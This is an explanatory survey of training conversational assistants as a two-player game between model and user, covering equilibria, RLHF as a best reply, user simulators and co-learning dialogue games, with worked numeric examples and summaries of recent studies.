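# Fine-tuning a conversational assistant as a two-player game between model and user

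## A conversation described as a game

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT is a computer program that takes turns writing messages with a person until one of them stops. Developers make one by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model, which means training it further on examples of good replies or on people's judgements of its own replies. They usually take the person's prompts as given and train the model to reply to them.

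Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, describe game theory as the formal study of conflict and cooperation, and they apply it wherever the actions of several agents depend on one another. A chat meets that condition because the usefulness of a reply depends on how the user asked the question, and users decide how much effort to put into a question based on what they expect the model to do with it.

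Researchers have formalized this game in several ways, with different pairs of players. In some formulations, the model plays with the user. In others, two versions of the model play against each other, and a person only supplies prompts or judges the replies. Both are called "two-player games", so they are easy to confuse, but a theorem about two competing versions of a model does not establish whether people and models will develop good habits with each other.

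### Training in three stages

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of them. The program generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with another question instead of an answer.

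Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the same calculation on better data. Human experts write good replies to sample prompts, and the model learns to give those replies high probability.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these choices so that it can score any reply. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

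*Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) treats all three stages as ways of preparing one player for a game. It is a position paper that contributes a notation and reports no experiments.

### Tokens, turns and payoffs

The notation is the one used for extensive-form games, which are drawn as trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that this form suits games in which players choose in a definite order, while a table (the strategic form) suits games in which they choose simultaneously.

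Liu and colleagues build the tree out of tokens. Each node is a state *s*, the string of all tokens so far. Each branch is an action *a*, the next token, and adding it to the end of the string gives the next state. The player function *P*(*s*) is 1 when it is the user's turn and 2 when it is the model's. An end marker passes the turn to the other player. A leaf *z* is a finished conversation.

Each player *i* has a policy πᵢ(*a* | *s*), which gives the probability of each next token *a* given the conversation so far, *s*. The same definitions work if *a* is a whole message. Nobody can write down a real person's policy, but a person has one in the sense that some messages are more likely than others at any given point.

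Multiply the probabilities of all the choices along a path and the product is the probability *d*(*z*) of that conversation. Some of the factors come from the user and some from the model. Each player collects rewards along the way, and their sum is the player's return *R*ᵢ(*z*). The expected return, or payoff, is the average over all conversations:

*R*ᵢ(π₁, π₂) = Σ *d*(*z*) · *R*ᵢ(*z*), summed over all finished conversations *z*.

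A model's average score depends on both the model's policy and the user's. When a developer reports that a model scores well on average, that result always depends on how a particular set of users writes prompts.

A person's payoff measures how desirable the outcome is to them, while the model's is whatever number the developers use in training, which the mathematics doesn't require the model to care about. The type of game depends on how the two returns are related. In a zero-sum game, *R*₁(*z*) + *R*₂(*z*) = 0, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who tries to trick a model into unsafe replies. In a common-interest game, *R*₁(*z*) = *R*₂(*z*). They think most ordinary use is of this type, though they offer no data for it. All other games are general-sum. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a simple case in *GTAlign*. When customers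 pay by the token, a long reply earns the provider money and costs the user money, but both want the reply to be right.

A best reply is a policy that earns a player the highest expected payoff against a given policy of the other player. If the user's policy never changes, the user is effectively part of the model's environment, and finding the model's best reply is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for a single learner. With only one player left, this is a decision problem, which Turocy and von Stengel would not normally call a game.

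If both policies can change, the usual thing to look for is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies (π₁\*, π₂\*) in which neither player can gain by changing only its own:

*R*₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ *R*₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every π₁, and *R*₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ *R*₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every π₂.

John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. A chat with a limit on its length is finite, so it has at least one. But the definition of an equilibrium considers only changes made by one player at a time. A game can have several equilibria, and some can be poor for every player.

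### Two ways to prompt, two ways to reply

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The user habitually writes either terse or detailed prompts, and the model habitually either answers at once or asks a question first. Both players get the same payoff, which one can interpret as the chance that the user gets what they needed, minus a penalty for wasted time.

| | Model answers | Model asks |
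|---|---|---|
| User writes a terse prompt | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| User writes a detailed prompt | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the model answers a terse prompt immediately, it often misunderstands what the user wants. Asking a clarifying question first avoids much of this problem, but it is mostly a nuisance when the prompt is already detailed.

Start from terse prompts and a model that asks. If the model switched to answering, the payoff would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and if the user switched to detail it would fall to 0.6. Neither gains by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Detailed prompts and immediate answers form another, worth 0.8, because the one-sided changes lead to 0.6 and 0.4. (There is a third, in which the user is terse 40% of the time and the model answers 20% of the time. It pays 0.64, and a small shift in either habit gives the other player a reason to move away from it.)

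If the model is trained on logged prompts and a share *p* of them is terse, answering earns 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) and asking earns 0.7*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). Asking earns more when *p* exceeds 0.4. A developer with mostly terse users therefore gets a model that asks, the users find that terse prompts work well enough with it, and the next batch of logs is terse again. Each round of training picks the better response to the logged prompts, but the model and its users settle at 0.7, although detailed prompts with direct answers would earn 0.8.

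In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and commits to a policy, and a follower then chooses a best reply to it. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg and his 1934 study of competing firms. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write the leader's problem as choosing π₁ to maximise *J*₁(π₁, π₂\*(π₁)), where *J*₁ is the leader's payoff and π₂\*(π₁) is the follower's best reply. If the follower has several equally good replies, the definition must also specify which one to use.

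If the model moves first and commits to asking, the user's best reply is a terse prompt, for a payoff of 0.7. If it commits to answering, the user's best reply is a detailed prompt, for a payoff of 0.8. The model should therefore commit to answering, even though asking is the better response to today's terse prompts. Until users adapt, each terse prompt earns 0.4 instead of the 0.7 it would have earned with asking, and it takes three later conversations at 0.8 to make up for one such loss.

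Unlike the table, the tree shows that the model reads the prompt before it replies, as it does in a real chat. A strategy in an extensive game specifies a choice for every point at which the player might have to move, such as "ask after a terse prompt, answer after a detailed one." A user who expects the model to follow this strategy will write a detailed prompt and get 0.8. The equilibrium at 0.7 holds only if the model would also ask after a detailed prompt. Training on terse prompts does nothing to prevent this, because conversations with detailed prompts never come up and so no reward applies to them. Zhu and colleagues report that language models often ask for clarification when the request is already clear.

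The flexible plan also avoids the losses of the transition, but it gives users less reason to write detailed prompts. Detail gains them 0.1 over a terse prompt, compared with 0.4 when the model always answers. Suppose that writing a detailed prompt takes effort worth 0.2 to the user, which the table leaves out. Users of the flexible model then stay terse and get 0.7. Users of the committed model switch to detail and get 0.6 after subtracting their effort, while the model's score rises to 0.8. The commitment now raises the model's score but leaves users worse off, so it is a strong assumption that real users share the model's payoff.

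### Do users reply to the model?

All this depends on users changing their habits when the model changes. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested that with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. Without knowing which system they had, participants used an older model (DALL-E 2), a newer one (DALL-E 3), or the newer one with another model covertly rewriting their prompts.

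People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when they had the better model. Rewriting prompts in a way hidden from users eliminated 58% of the gain.

This is good evidence that people respond to a model's policy within minutes, but weaker evidence that they find their best reply. Participants could see immediately how close each picture came, and those who finished in the top fifth earned a bonus of 8 dollars on top of a base payment of 4. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form gets no such feedback or bonus, and may never discover that a longer prompt would have helped.

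Another possible objection is that a single user is not a player. Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, reserves game theory for decision makers who are conscious that their actions affect each other. Two newspaper publishers in one city play a game with each other when they set prices, but not with their readers, because each reader ignores their own effect on the publisher. Within a conversation, the user meets Rasmusen's condition, since every message changes the model's reply. In relation to the model's policy, the user is much more like the newspaper reader, because one person's prompts will not alter the next round of training. Users can still be followers in a Stackelberg game, which requires only that they respond to a policy and that the developer takes their response into account.

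### A published payoff table

Zhu and colleagues use a table similar to the invented one, except that the payoffs differ between the players. The user asks a vague or a detailed question, and the model answers directly, asks for clarification, or answers and adds a follow-up question. A vague question with a direct answer is an equilibrium and gives each side a payoff of 1. A detailed question with an answer and a follow-up would give each side 3.

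They call the situation a prisoner's dilemma and write that each player has an incentive to leave the better outcome. If so, it is a harder problem than the one above. In Turocy and von Stengel's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A leader who commits to cooperating therefore gets exploited. Moving first solves a coordination problem, but it does not remove the incentive to defect. Removing that incentive requires changing the payoffs, as in Turocy and von Stengel's example of an internet provider whose contract lets customers cancel if the service is bad. The cancellation clause takes away the provider's profit from poor service, which creates a good equilibrium that did not exist before.

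GTAlign, the method of Zhu and colleagues, has the model write out a payoff table before each reply and choose the cell with the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs. A small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to do this with a reward of the same form, √(*UL*), where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* the model's. The user's welfare is half answer quality and half brevity and speed. As much as 40% of the model's "welfare" scores the format and soundness of its reasoning, so *L* is a training score that hardly represents anyone's interests. The scoring also penalizes tables that give both players the same payoff in a cell, because the model tended to produce them. This rules out common-interest games, which seems odd for an assistant.

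The method improved replies. Social welfare was 7.2% higher on average than under the other rewards tested, and three human raters gave the replies 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 after supervised fine-tuning alone. But the model learned from stored questions and a judge model's scores, without live users. The experiment therefore does not show whether real users would follow the model to the better outcome by moving from vague questions to detailed ones.

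### What each side keeps to itself

Liu and colleagues develop their notation for games of perfect information, in which each player knows every earlier move. This is true of the text of a chat, since the user and the model both have access to every earlier message, but it leaves out anything that was never written down.

The first omission is the user's intent. Two people can type the same words and want different things, so the same transcript can be a success for one and a failure for the other. The return therefore has to depend on the user's goal *g* as well as the conversation *z*, so *R*(*z*) becomes *R*(*z*, *g*). Game theorists handle this with a chance move at the root of the tree, which draws *g* and shows it only to the user, so the model has to choose its replies without observing which branch it is on. Without a hidden goal, it is hard to see why a clarifying question would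 ever raise the return, since a model that was given the user's goal would gain nothing by asking about it.

One can try to avoid the complication by averaging over goals, giving each transcript the average return of the people who produce it. This works exactly if the user policy is fixed, but fails when users change how they write. If people with complicated requests start adding detail while people with simple ones stay terse, a terse prompt becomes more likely to come from someone with a simple request, and the old averages are wrong.

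The other omission is on the model's side, since the user does not see the basis for its statements. A model may have a solid basis for one statement and almost none for another, yet write both in the same confident tone. Liu and colleagues discuss false but plausible statements of this kind and attribute them to the lack of a model of the world that could check them. They also sketch an extension to partly observed states, in which the model must infer what the user conceals or fails to mention, but they leave the full formulation to future work.

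### Who plays whom

The terms "leader" and "follower" do not by themselves identify the players. In Cai and colleagues' basic case, the game is between two policies, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its reply to the other's. The people who compare the replies make no moves in the game. In the leader–follower methods the survey describes for preference learning, the follower can be the reward model. In its attacker–defender games, a program often writes the hostile prompts.

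The main formulations differ in the role they give the user. When the user is the "environment", their behaviour shapes the conversation but does not respond strategically to training. When the user is the "judge", their preferences decide the payoffs.

| Formulation | The two players | Payoffs | Role of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or simulated user | The model, and a user whose policy does not change | The model earns a score for its reply or for the conversation; training ignores any payoff to the user | Environment |
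| Dialogue games with learning on both sides | Two models, one of which may write the user's turns | A shared score for completing a task, separate scores in a negotiation, or opposite scores for attacker and defender | Player, with a program in the person's place |
| Signalling with shared interests | An informed sender, and a receiver who acts on the message | The same for both, depending on the receiver's action | Player, as sender or receiver |
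| Signalling with different interests | An informed sender, and a receiver who acts on the message | Different for each, depending on the receiver's action | Player, as sender or receiver |
| Assistance game | A user who knows the goal, and a model that does not | For both, the value of the outcome by the user's goal | Player |
| Preference game over single replies | Two versions of the model | The probability that one's own reply wins the comparison, often less a charge for moving away from the starting model | Judge |
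| Preference game over conversations | Two versions of the model, each in a conversation of its own | The probability that one's own conversation wins the comparison | Environment and judge |
| Users who adapt or give strategic feedback | The model or its developer, and the users | For the model, its training score; for users, their benefit less their effort | Player |

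## Training the model against a fixed or simulated user

The easiest way to deal with the second player is to fix the user's policy and train only the model. Developers usually do this by writing a program that takes the user's turns. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the resulting problem, but the solution is only as good as the developers' guess about how the user behaves.

### From two players to one

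Liu and colleagues show that a fixed user policy turns the game into a Markov decision process, the standard description of one learner in an environment that responds with some randomness. It has states, actions, rewards and a transition probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *y*), the chance that action *y* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

To build one from a chat, look only at the moments when the model has to reply. The state *s* is the transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message, and the action *y* is the model's whole reply. The user then writes a message *x* with probability π₁(*x* | *s*, *y*). Adding *y* and *x* to the transcript gives the new state *s*′, so

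*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *y*) = π₁(*x* | *s*, *y*).

If π₁ never changes, *P* doesn't either, so the user's side of the game is a list of fixed probabilities.

One can then work out the model's best policy backwards. Let *Q*(*s*, *y*) be the return to expect if the model replies *y* in state *s* and makes the best choices after that. On the last turn, *Q* is just the score of the finished conversation. On earlier turns,

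*Q*(*s*, *y*) = Σ π₁(*x* | *s*, *y*) · max *Q*(*s*′, *y*′),

where the sum runs over the user's possible messages *x* and the maximum over the model's next replies *y*′. The best policy picks the reply with the highest *Q* in every state. There are far too many transcripts to do this exactly, so reinforcement learning estimates it from samples. The result is a best reply to π₁. It is half of a Nash equilibrium only if π₁ also happens to be a best reply to it, and nothing in the training checks that.

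When the user policy is fixed, training remains a one-player problem even if the user has a hidden goal *g*, because we can average over the possible goals. Each goal's weight in that average is *P*(*g* | *s*), which Bayes' rule gives from how common the goal is and how likely a user with that goal was to write the messages in *s*. The probabilities of the model's own replies cancel because the model chose them without seeing *g*.

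### Copying a player and replying to one

Liu and colleagues use this reduction to reinterpret the three stages of training. They treat pre-training as behaviour cloning (learning a policy by imitating recorded actions). On their reading, documents are a rough log of conversations between average players, and the model learns to act like the average second player. Supervised fine-tuning clones a better player. Both stages maximise the average of log π(*a* | *s*) over the recorded states and actions, counting every token in pre-training but only the answer's tokens in fine-tuning.

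In RLHF, the algorithm changes the probability of each token in the model's own replies in proportion to *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return if the model takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy. This favours moves that lead to high scores, whereas cloning makes every recorded move more likely, including mistakes. With enough training, the model should approach a best response to the fixed user, as measured by the reward model.

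There is no reason to expect a copy of the average player to be better than average, so the improvement has to come from selected data or from a score. A model that has learned both sides of many conversations can also write the user's side, which makes realistic simulators possible. Since the outcome also depends on who wrote the prompts, Liu and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately model and train the first player to produce better data.

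Otherwise, the account mostly renames old procedures. Predicting the next token is the same calculation whether or not one calls the text a game, and a novel or a table of rainfall has no second player to copy. Liu and colleagues ask whether splitting documents into questions and answers would improve training, but leave the question to future work. They also call the policy that fine-tuning copies "optimal". The experts' answers may be good, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they are best replies to any particular population of users.

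Calling RLHF a best reply also needs a qualification, because its usual form ends the conversation after one message from the model. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this setup as a contextual bandit, a problem with a context, one action and one reward. The model therefore learns a best reply to a user who sends a message and never writes again. If the model asks a clarifying question, the reward model scores the question alone, because the user never answers.

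### Playing the conversation to the end

Training has to include the user's later turns in order to credit the model's question with the answer it brings. Real people are too slow and expensive to answer every trial message, so developers use a user simulator. A program draws a goal and gives it to the simulator but not to the model. The simulator and the model take turns until the simulator produces an end marker or the conversation reaches a limit. A judge, usually another language model, scores the transcript, and an algorithm makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. Each of these conversations is called a rollout.

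The judge can score each turn or the whole conversation. A conversation-level score is closer to what the user cares about, but it doesn't show which replies raised or lowered it. If the model asks a good question at turn one and ruins the conversation at turn four, training on a single low score also makes the model less likely to ask the question.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving each reply the average score of the conversations that could follow it. The score is task success plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much compute, so the method looks only a few turns ahead. Two turns gave a good balance between compute and benefit.

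In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply contains code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks what the user wants. A judge that rates immediate helpfulness prefers the code. A score based only on task success gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Looking two or three turns ahead clearly favours the question, because the simulated user's answer leads to a correct function.

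Wu and colleagues trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B this way, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In simulated conversations about hard maths problems, accuracy reached 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the same model prompted to be proactive. On a separate benchmark, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so it had partly just learned to ask more often.

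The method of Gao and colleagues, REFUEL, compares two futures instead of averaging over many. The model talks with the simulator up to a randomly chosen turn, then writes two different replies, *y* and *y*′, to the same transcript. Both conversations run to the end and receive scores *r* and *r*′. Everything before the split is identical, so *r* − *r*′ is an unbiased estimate of how much better *y* is than *y*′ at that point. Either conversation may go well by luck, but the luck averages out over many pairs. The algorithm then fits a new policy so that

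(1/η) · [log(π_new(*y* | *s*) / π_old(*y* | *s*)) − log(π_new(*y*′ | *s*) / π_old(*y*′ | *s*))] ≈ *r* − *r*′,

where η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.5 and the first conversation scores 2 points higher, the odds of *y* against *y*′ go up by a factor of about 2.7.

The current model also writes the turns before the split, so it trains on the kind of transcript it will be given in use. Training on conversations that another model wrote causes covariate shift, meaning that the situations in training differ from those in use.

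Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. Start from a uniformly random policy and run *T* rounds. At least one of the resulting policies then falls short of a comparison policy by no more than a constant times

*H*√(1/*T*) + *H*√(*C*ε),

where *H* is the number of turns and ε is the average squared error of the fit. *C* measures how much more often the comparison policy reaches a transcript, or writes a reply, than the policies in training do. If the model never asks questions during training, *C* is infinite for a policy that does, and the theorem gives no guarantee against it. Both payoffs are also averages over the simulator's behaviour, so the guarantee does not extend to real users.

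In the experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the user and GPT-4 judged. After two rounds, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version in 55% of comparisons at the first turn and 59% at the fifth, while the win rate of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from 70% to 55%. So the method helped mainly in long conversations, as one would expect from giving credit to early turns. Gao and colleagues also ran tests that took the user's messages from existing dialogues, regardless of what the model had said. REFUEL had the highest win rates there too, but a user whose messages are fixed in advance cannot answer a clarifying question.

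### A user who may not stay

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of a wrong simulator. If the model answers at once, it succeeds with probability 0.6. If it asks a question first, it loses 0.1 for the wasted time and succeeds if the user stays to answer, which happens with probability *q*. The expected score for asking is *q* − 0.1, so asking is better than answering at once only if *q* exceeds 0.7.

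Suppose the simulated user stays 95% of the time when the model asks a question, but real users stay only 65% of the time. Training against the simulator teaches the model to ask. The developer sees the score rise from 0.6 to 0.85, while the payoff with real users falls from 0.6 to 0.55. More training against the same simulator reinforces the model's tendency to ask, even though asking is the worse choice with real users.

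A more accurate simulator doesn't necessarily help. A simulator with *q* = 0.75 is much closer to the truth, but the model still learns the same mistake. The model learns the right habit from a less accurate simulator with *q* = 0.4, because 0.4 is on the correct side of 0.7.

Users also differ. If half of them stay 95% of the time and the other half 65%, asking everyone is worth 0.7. A model that could tell the two groups apart would ask only the patient users and get 0.725. It can't learn this from a simulator with a single temperament.

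Errors in the simulator can build up over a conversation. Suppose that at every turn the simulator's probability for any set of next messages is within ε of the real user's. After *H* user messages, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be off by as much as *H*ε, or 0.25 when ε = 0.05 and *H* = 5. This is a worst case, but it shows why a simulator that seems accurate over one turn may be inaccurate over ten.

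A user's patience may not be a fixed number. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learned to ask questions by practicing on simulated users with limited patience, and then worked with human participants. It reports that useful strategies carried over to people, but that participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simple model of impatience did not predict. The suggested explanation is that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and continue while something important is missing. If so, *q* depends on what the assistant has already asked, and a good first question lowers the chance of an answer to the second.

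### How simulated users differ from people

The usual way to make a simulator is to tell an assistant model to play a user, but developers have trained these models to be helpful and clear, unlike many users. *AutoSim* (2026) compares a prompted simulator with real people using a conversational search system. The simulator averaged 37.5 words per message and the people averaged 12.8. Instructions to be terse and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), people reviewed simulated versions of themselves talking to coding agents, and some found the simulations wordier, more formal, or more insistent on the same point than they were.

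Simulated users can make a task easier or harder than real users do, which matters more than their style. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MIMESIS* by keeping the agent fixed and changing only the user. On τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses tools to help customers, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users. With three leading commercial models as the user, it succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4%. With two small models that had only been pre-trained, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. With models built to simulate users, the rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

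Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, used records of real customers talking to merchants' service agents to predict whether a customer would leave contact details. About 51% of the real customers did. General-purpose models playing the same customers did so between 6% and 80% of the time. To improve on this, Chen and colleagues fixed the assistant and trained the simulated user, reversing the usual roles. The simulated user's reward depended on whether the conversation reached the same final level of interest as the real one, and by a similar route. Another language model had inferred those levels from the transcripts.

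The resulting simulator predicted customers' decisions better than the alternatives, and human annotators could hardly tell its conversations from real ones. The prediction result is more useful for training, because a simulator can sound entirely human and still have the wrong *q*.

### Tests on people

A direct way to judge a simulator is to train an assistant with it and then have people use that assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), changing only the simulator and keeping the starting model, judges and training algorithm the same.

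They made all their simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The role-playing simulator received a goal and an instruction to act like a user. The learned simulator was trained by behaviour cloning of the first player, the user. They fine-tuned the same model on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The assistants all started from a 3-billion-parameter model and trained on conversations of up to five exchanges. Two other language models scored each conversation using the user's goal, which was hidden from the assistant.

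In the user study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. At every turn they saw both replies side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won only 50.6% against the untrained one (confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no measurable preference for it.

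Yet its own training score had risen a great deal. The scores below, out of 100, show how each assistant did with different simulated users. The later learned simulator was built from WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants, and was not used in training.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with learned user |
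|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Later learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would think the two trained assistants equally good. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable the role-playing user is. Its transition probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so the model sees only a narrow range of conversations. Another comparison supports this explanation. An assistant trained with a role-playing user fell further behind with each turn when the learned simulator played the user, but the gap hardly changed when a role-playing user did.

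Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing user with real opening messages and with personas such as an impatient user. Both helped, but the learned simulator still gave better results. Using a larger model significantly improved results for the learned simulator but not for the role-playing user. These comparisons come from WildBench, a benchmark judged by language models. Of the role-playing users, only the simplest was included in the study with people. WildBench also draws on WildChat conversations. They kept the test conversations out of the simulator's training data, but both sets come from the same population of users, which probably favours the learned simulator.

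CollabLLM seems to contradict the result for role-playing users. Wu and colleagues also trained against a role-playing simulated user, then had 201 people write documents with either the trained model or one of two untrained baselines. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the plain base model. The difference may come from the training, which rewarded engagement and brevity directly. It also looked only a few turns ahead, so the simulated user had less time to drift from realistic behaviour. Another possible reason is that Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant. Nobody has tested these explanations separately with real users, so we can't conclude that role-playing simulators are useless.

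Neither study could measure users' patience, because participants had to stay for at least eight turns with CollabLLM and at least five in the study by Suh and colleagues. They couldn't leave early if a question annoyed them, which corresponds to setting *q* to 1 in the example.

### Tests on other simulators

Several papers from October 2026 tested their trained models with other programs. Phan and colleagues built a user simulator from real conversations and from people's own reports of why they wrote each message and how they reacted to the reply. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway or not cooperating when asked for clarification. They then froze the simulator, used it to train agents in eight environments, and tested those agents with nine user simulators they had not encountered in training. With all nine simulators, these agents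 did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

That is good evidence that the agents did not just learn the quirks of one simulator. It is weaker evidence that they would do well with people, because simulators can share a fault. The three commercial models in the τ-bench comparison were all about 20 points too easy, so an agent that did well with all of them could still disappoint customers.

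Training with a harder user is not automatically a remedy either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains tool-using agents with strong or weak simulated users, then swaps the users. In one comparison, the agents trained with weak users lost less performance when the test user became weak, but only because they had done worse with the strong user. With the weak user, they did no better than the agents trained with strong users. The paper proposes teaching the agent to track what the task needs and what is still missing, which is close to the inference problem in assistance games.

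*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator to supply the reward as well. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and the assistant trains to maximise the average rating over the conversation. This gives a reward at every turn without a separate judge.

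They tested the assistants on WildBench, again with a language model as judge. Training raised the share of requirements a small assistant met from 28.8% to 41.4%. It reached 41.1% with the same simulator and a separate judge, and 39.8% with a role-playing user and a separate judge. The gaps between these three results are small compared with the variation between sampling runs, which had standard deviations of up to about one point. The clearer benefit of training without the judge is that it took less than half the computation.

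The simulator's ratings only roughly match what people think. Naous and colleagues compared them with real users' ratings of 909 conversations and found correlations of about 0.4. Real users seldom state their assessments, so the simulator learned from assessments that a language model had inferred. When the same program simulates the user and rates the assistant, a mistake about what users like can distort both the simulated behavior and the ratings. Averaging ratings over turns also doesn't account for users who leave early. If someone gives up after the first question, the conversation is shorter, but its average rating may still be fairly good.

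### Where the records run out

A learned simulator is most reliable in situations that its data covers well. Suh and colleagues built theirs from WildChat conversations dating from April 2023 to May 2024, in which the assistants were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those models rarely asked questions, the data contains little evidence about whether people stay to answer one. Training can then push the new assistant towards asking questions, where the simulator's *q* is a guess. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest starting short rollouts from real conversations or retraining the simulator along the way.

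Training against a simulated user can go wrong even if every real user follows the same rule as before, because the simulator may have learned that rule badly for unfamiliar situations. People may also change the rule once they get used to a new assistant, as the participants did in Jahani and colleagues' image experiment. New records can correct the simulator in both cases, but if people change the rule, the correction goes out of date as soon as the next assistant appears.

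## Dialogue games in which both sides learn

One way to keep a simulated user up to date is to let it learn alongside the assistant. Developers then only have to specify what the user wants, and training determines how such a user would behave with the current model. Developers hope the two policies will settle at a Nash equilibrium. Whether they do depends largely on how the two payoffs are related.

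### A moving target

If the user is also learning, the user policy π₁ changes after every round of training. This changes the model's transition probabilities, so its environment is non-stationary. The model's estimates of *Q* mix results from many past versions of the user, and a reply that worked against an early version may fail against the current one. The user has the same problem because the model is changing too.

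Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, describe dialogue in which both sides learn as a feedback loop, with each side adapting to what it has learned about the other. They add that training the two sides separately is no solution, because each policy would be optimal with the partner it trained with but not necessarily with the other policy.

The game of matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose both players start with heads and take turns switching to their best reply.

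| Round | Matcher | Opponent | Matcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | +1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

In the next round the matcher goes back to heads and the cycle starts again. Over a full cycle each player shows heads half the time, so their average policies are the equilibrium. But each player's latest policy is always to show one particular side of the coin, and an opponent who knows it can win every round.

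Smaller steps don't fix this. Let *p* and *q* be the two players' probabilities of showing heads, and write *u* = 2*p* − 1 and *v* = 2*q* − 1, so that the equilibrium is at *u* = *v* = 0. The matcher's expected payoff is *uv* and the opponent's is −*uv*. If both players repeatedly take a small step of size η in the direction that improves their own payoff, then

*u* becomes *u* + η*v*, and *v* becomes *v* − η*u*.

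Each such step multiplies *u*² + *v*² by 1 + η², so the two policies spiral slowly away from the equilibrium until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all policies so far approaches an equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that the latest policies approach one. The best replies in the table converge only in the first sense. The difference matters because developers normally release the latest version of a model. To play the average policy, they would have to keep every version and draw one at random at the start of each conversation, which is expensive with large models. Averaging the models' parameters is cheaper, but it generally produces a different policy.

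A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy can stop the circling. Suppose the reference policy shows heads half the time and the penalty pulls each player back towards it with strength τ. Each step then multiplies *u*² + *v*² by (1 − ητ)² + η². With η = τ = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so the latest policies spiral inwards to the equilibrium, which is also the reference in this example. With a different reference and a small penalty, they would settle only near the equilibrium. Nash methods for learning from preferences use a similar penalty.

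Players who want the same thing can also keep switching strategies without settling. In the earlier table of prompting habits, a user who writes terse prompts and a model that answers immediately get a shared payoff of 0.4. The user's best reply is to add detail, and the model's is to ask questions. If both switch together, they get 0.6. Their best replies are now terse prompts and immediate answers, so they switch back to 0.4 and the cycle repeats. They average 0.5, although the two stable combinations give 0.7 and 0.8.

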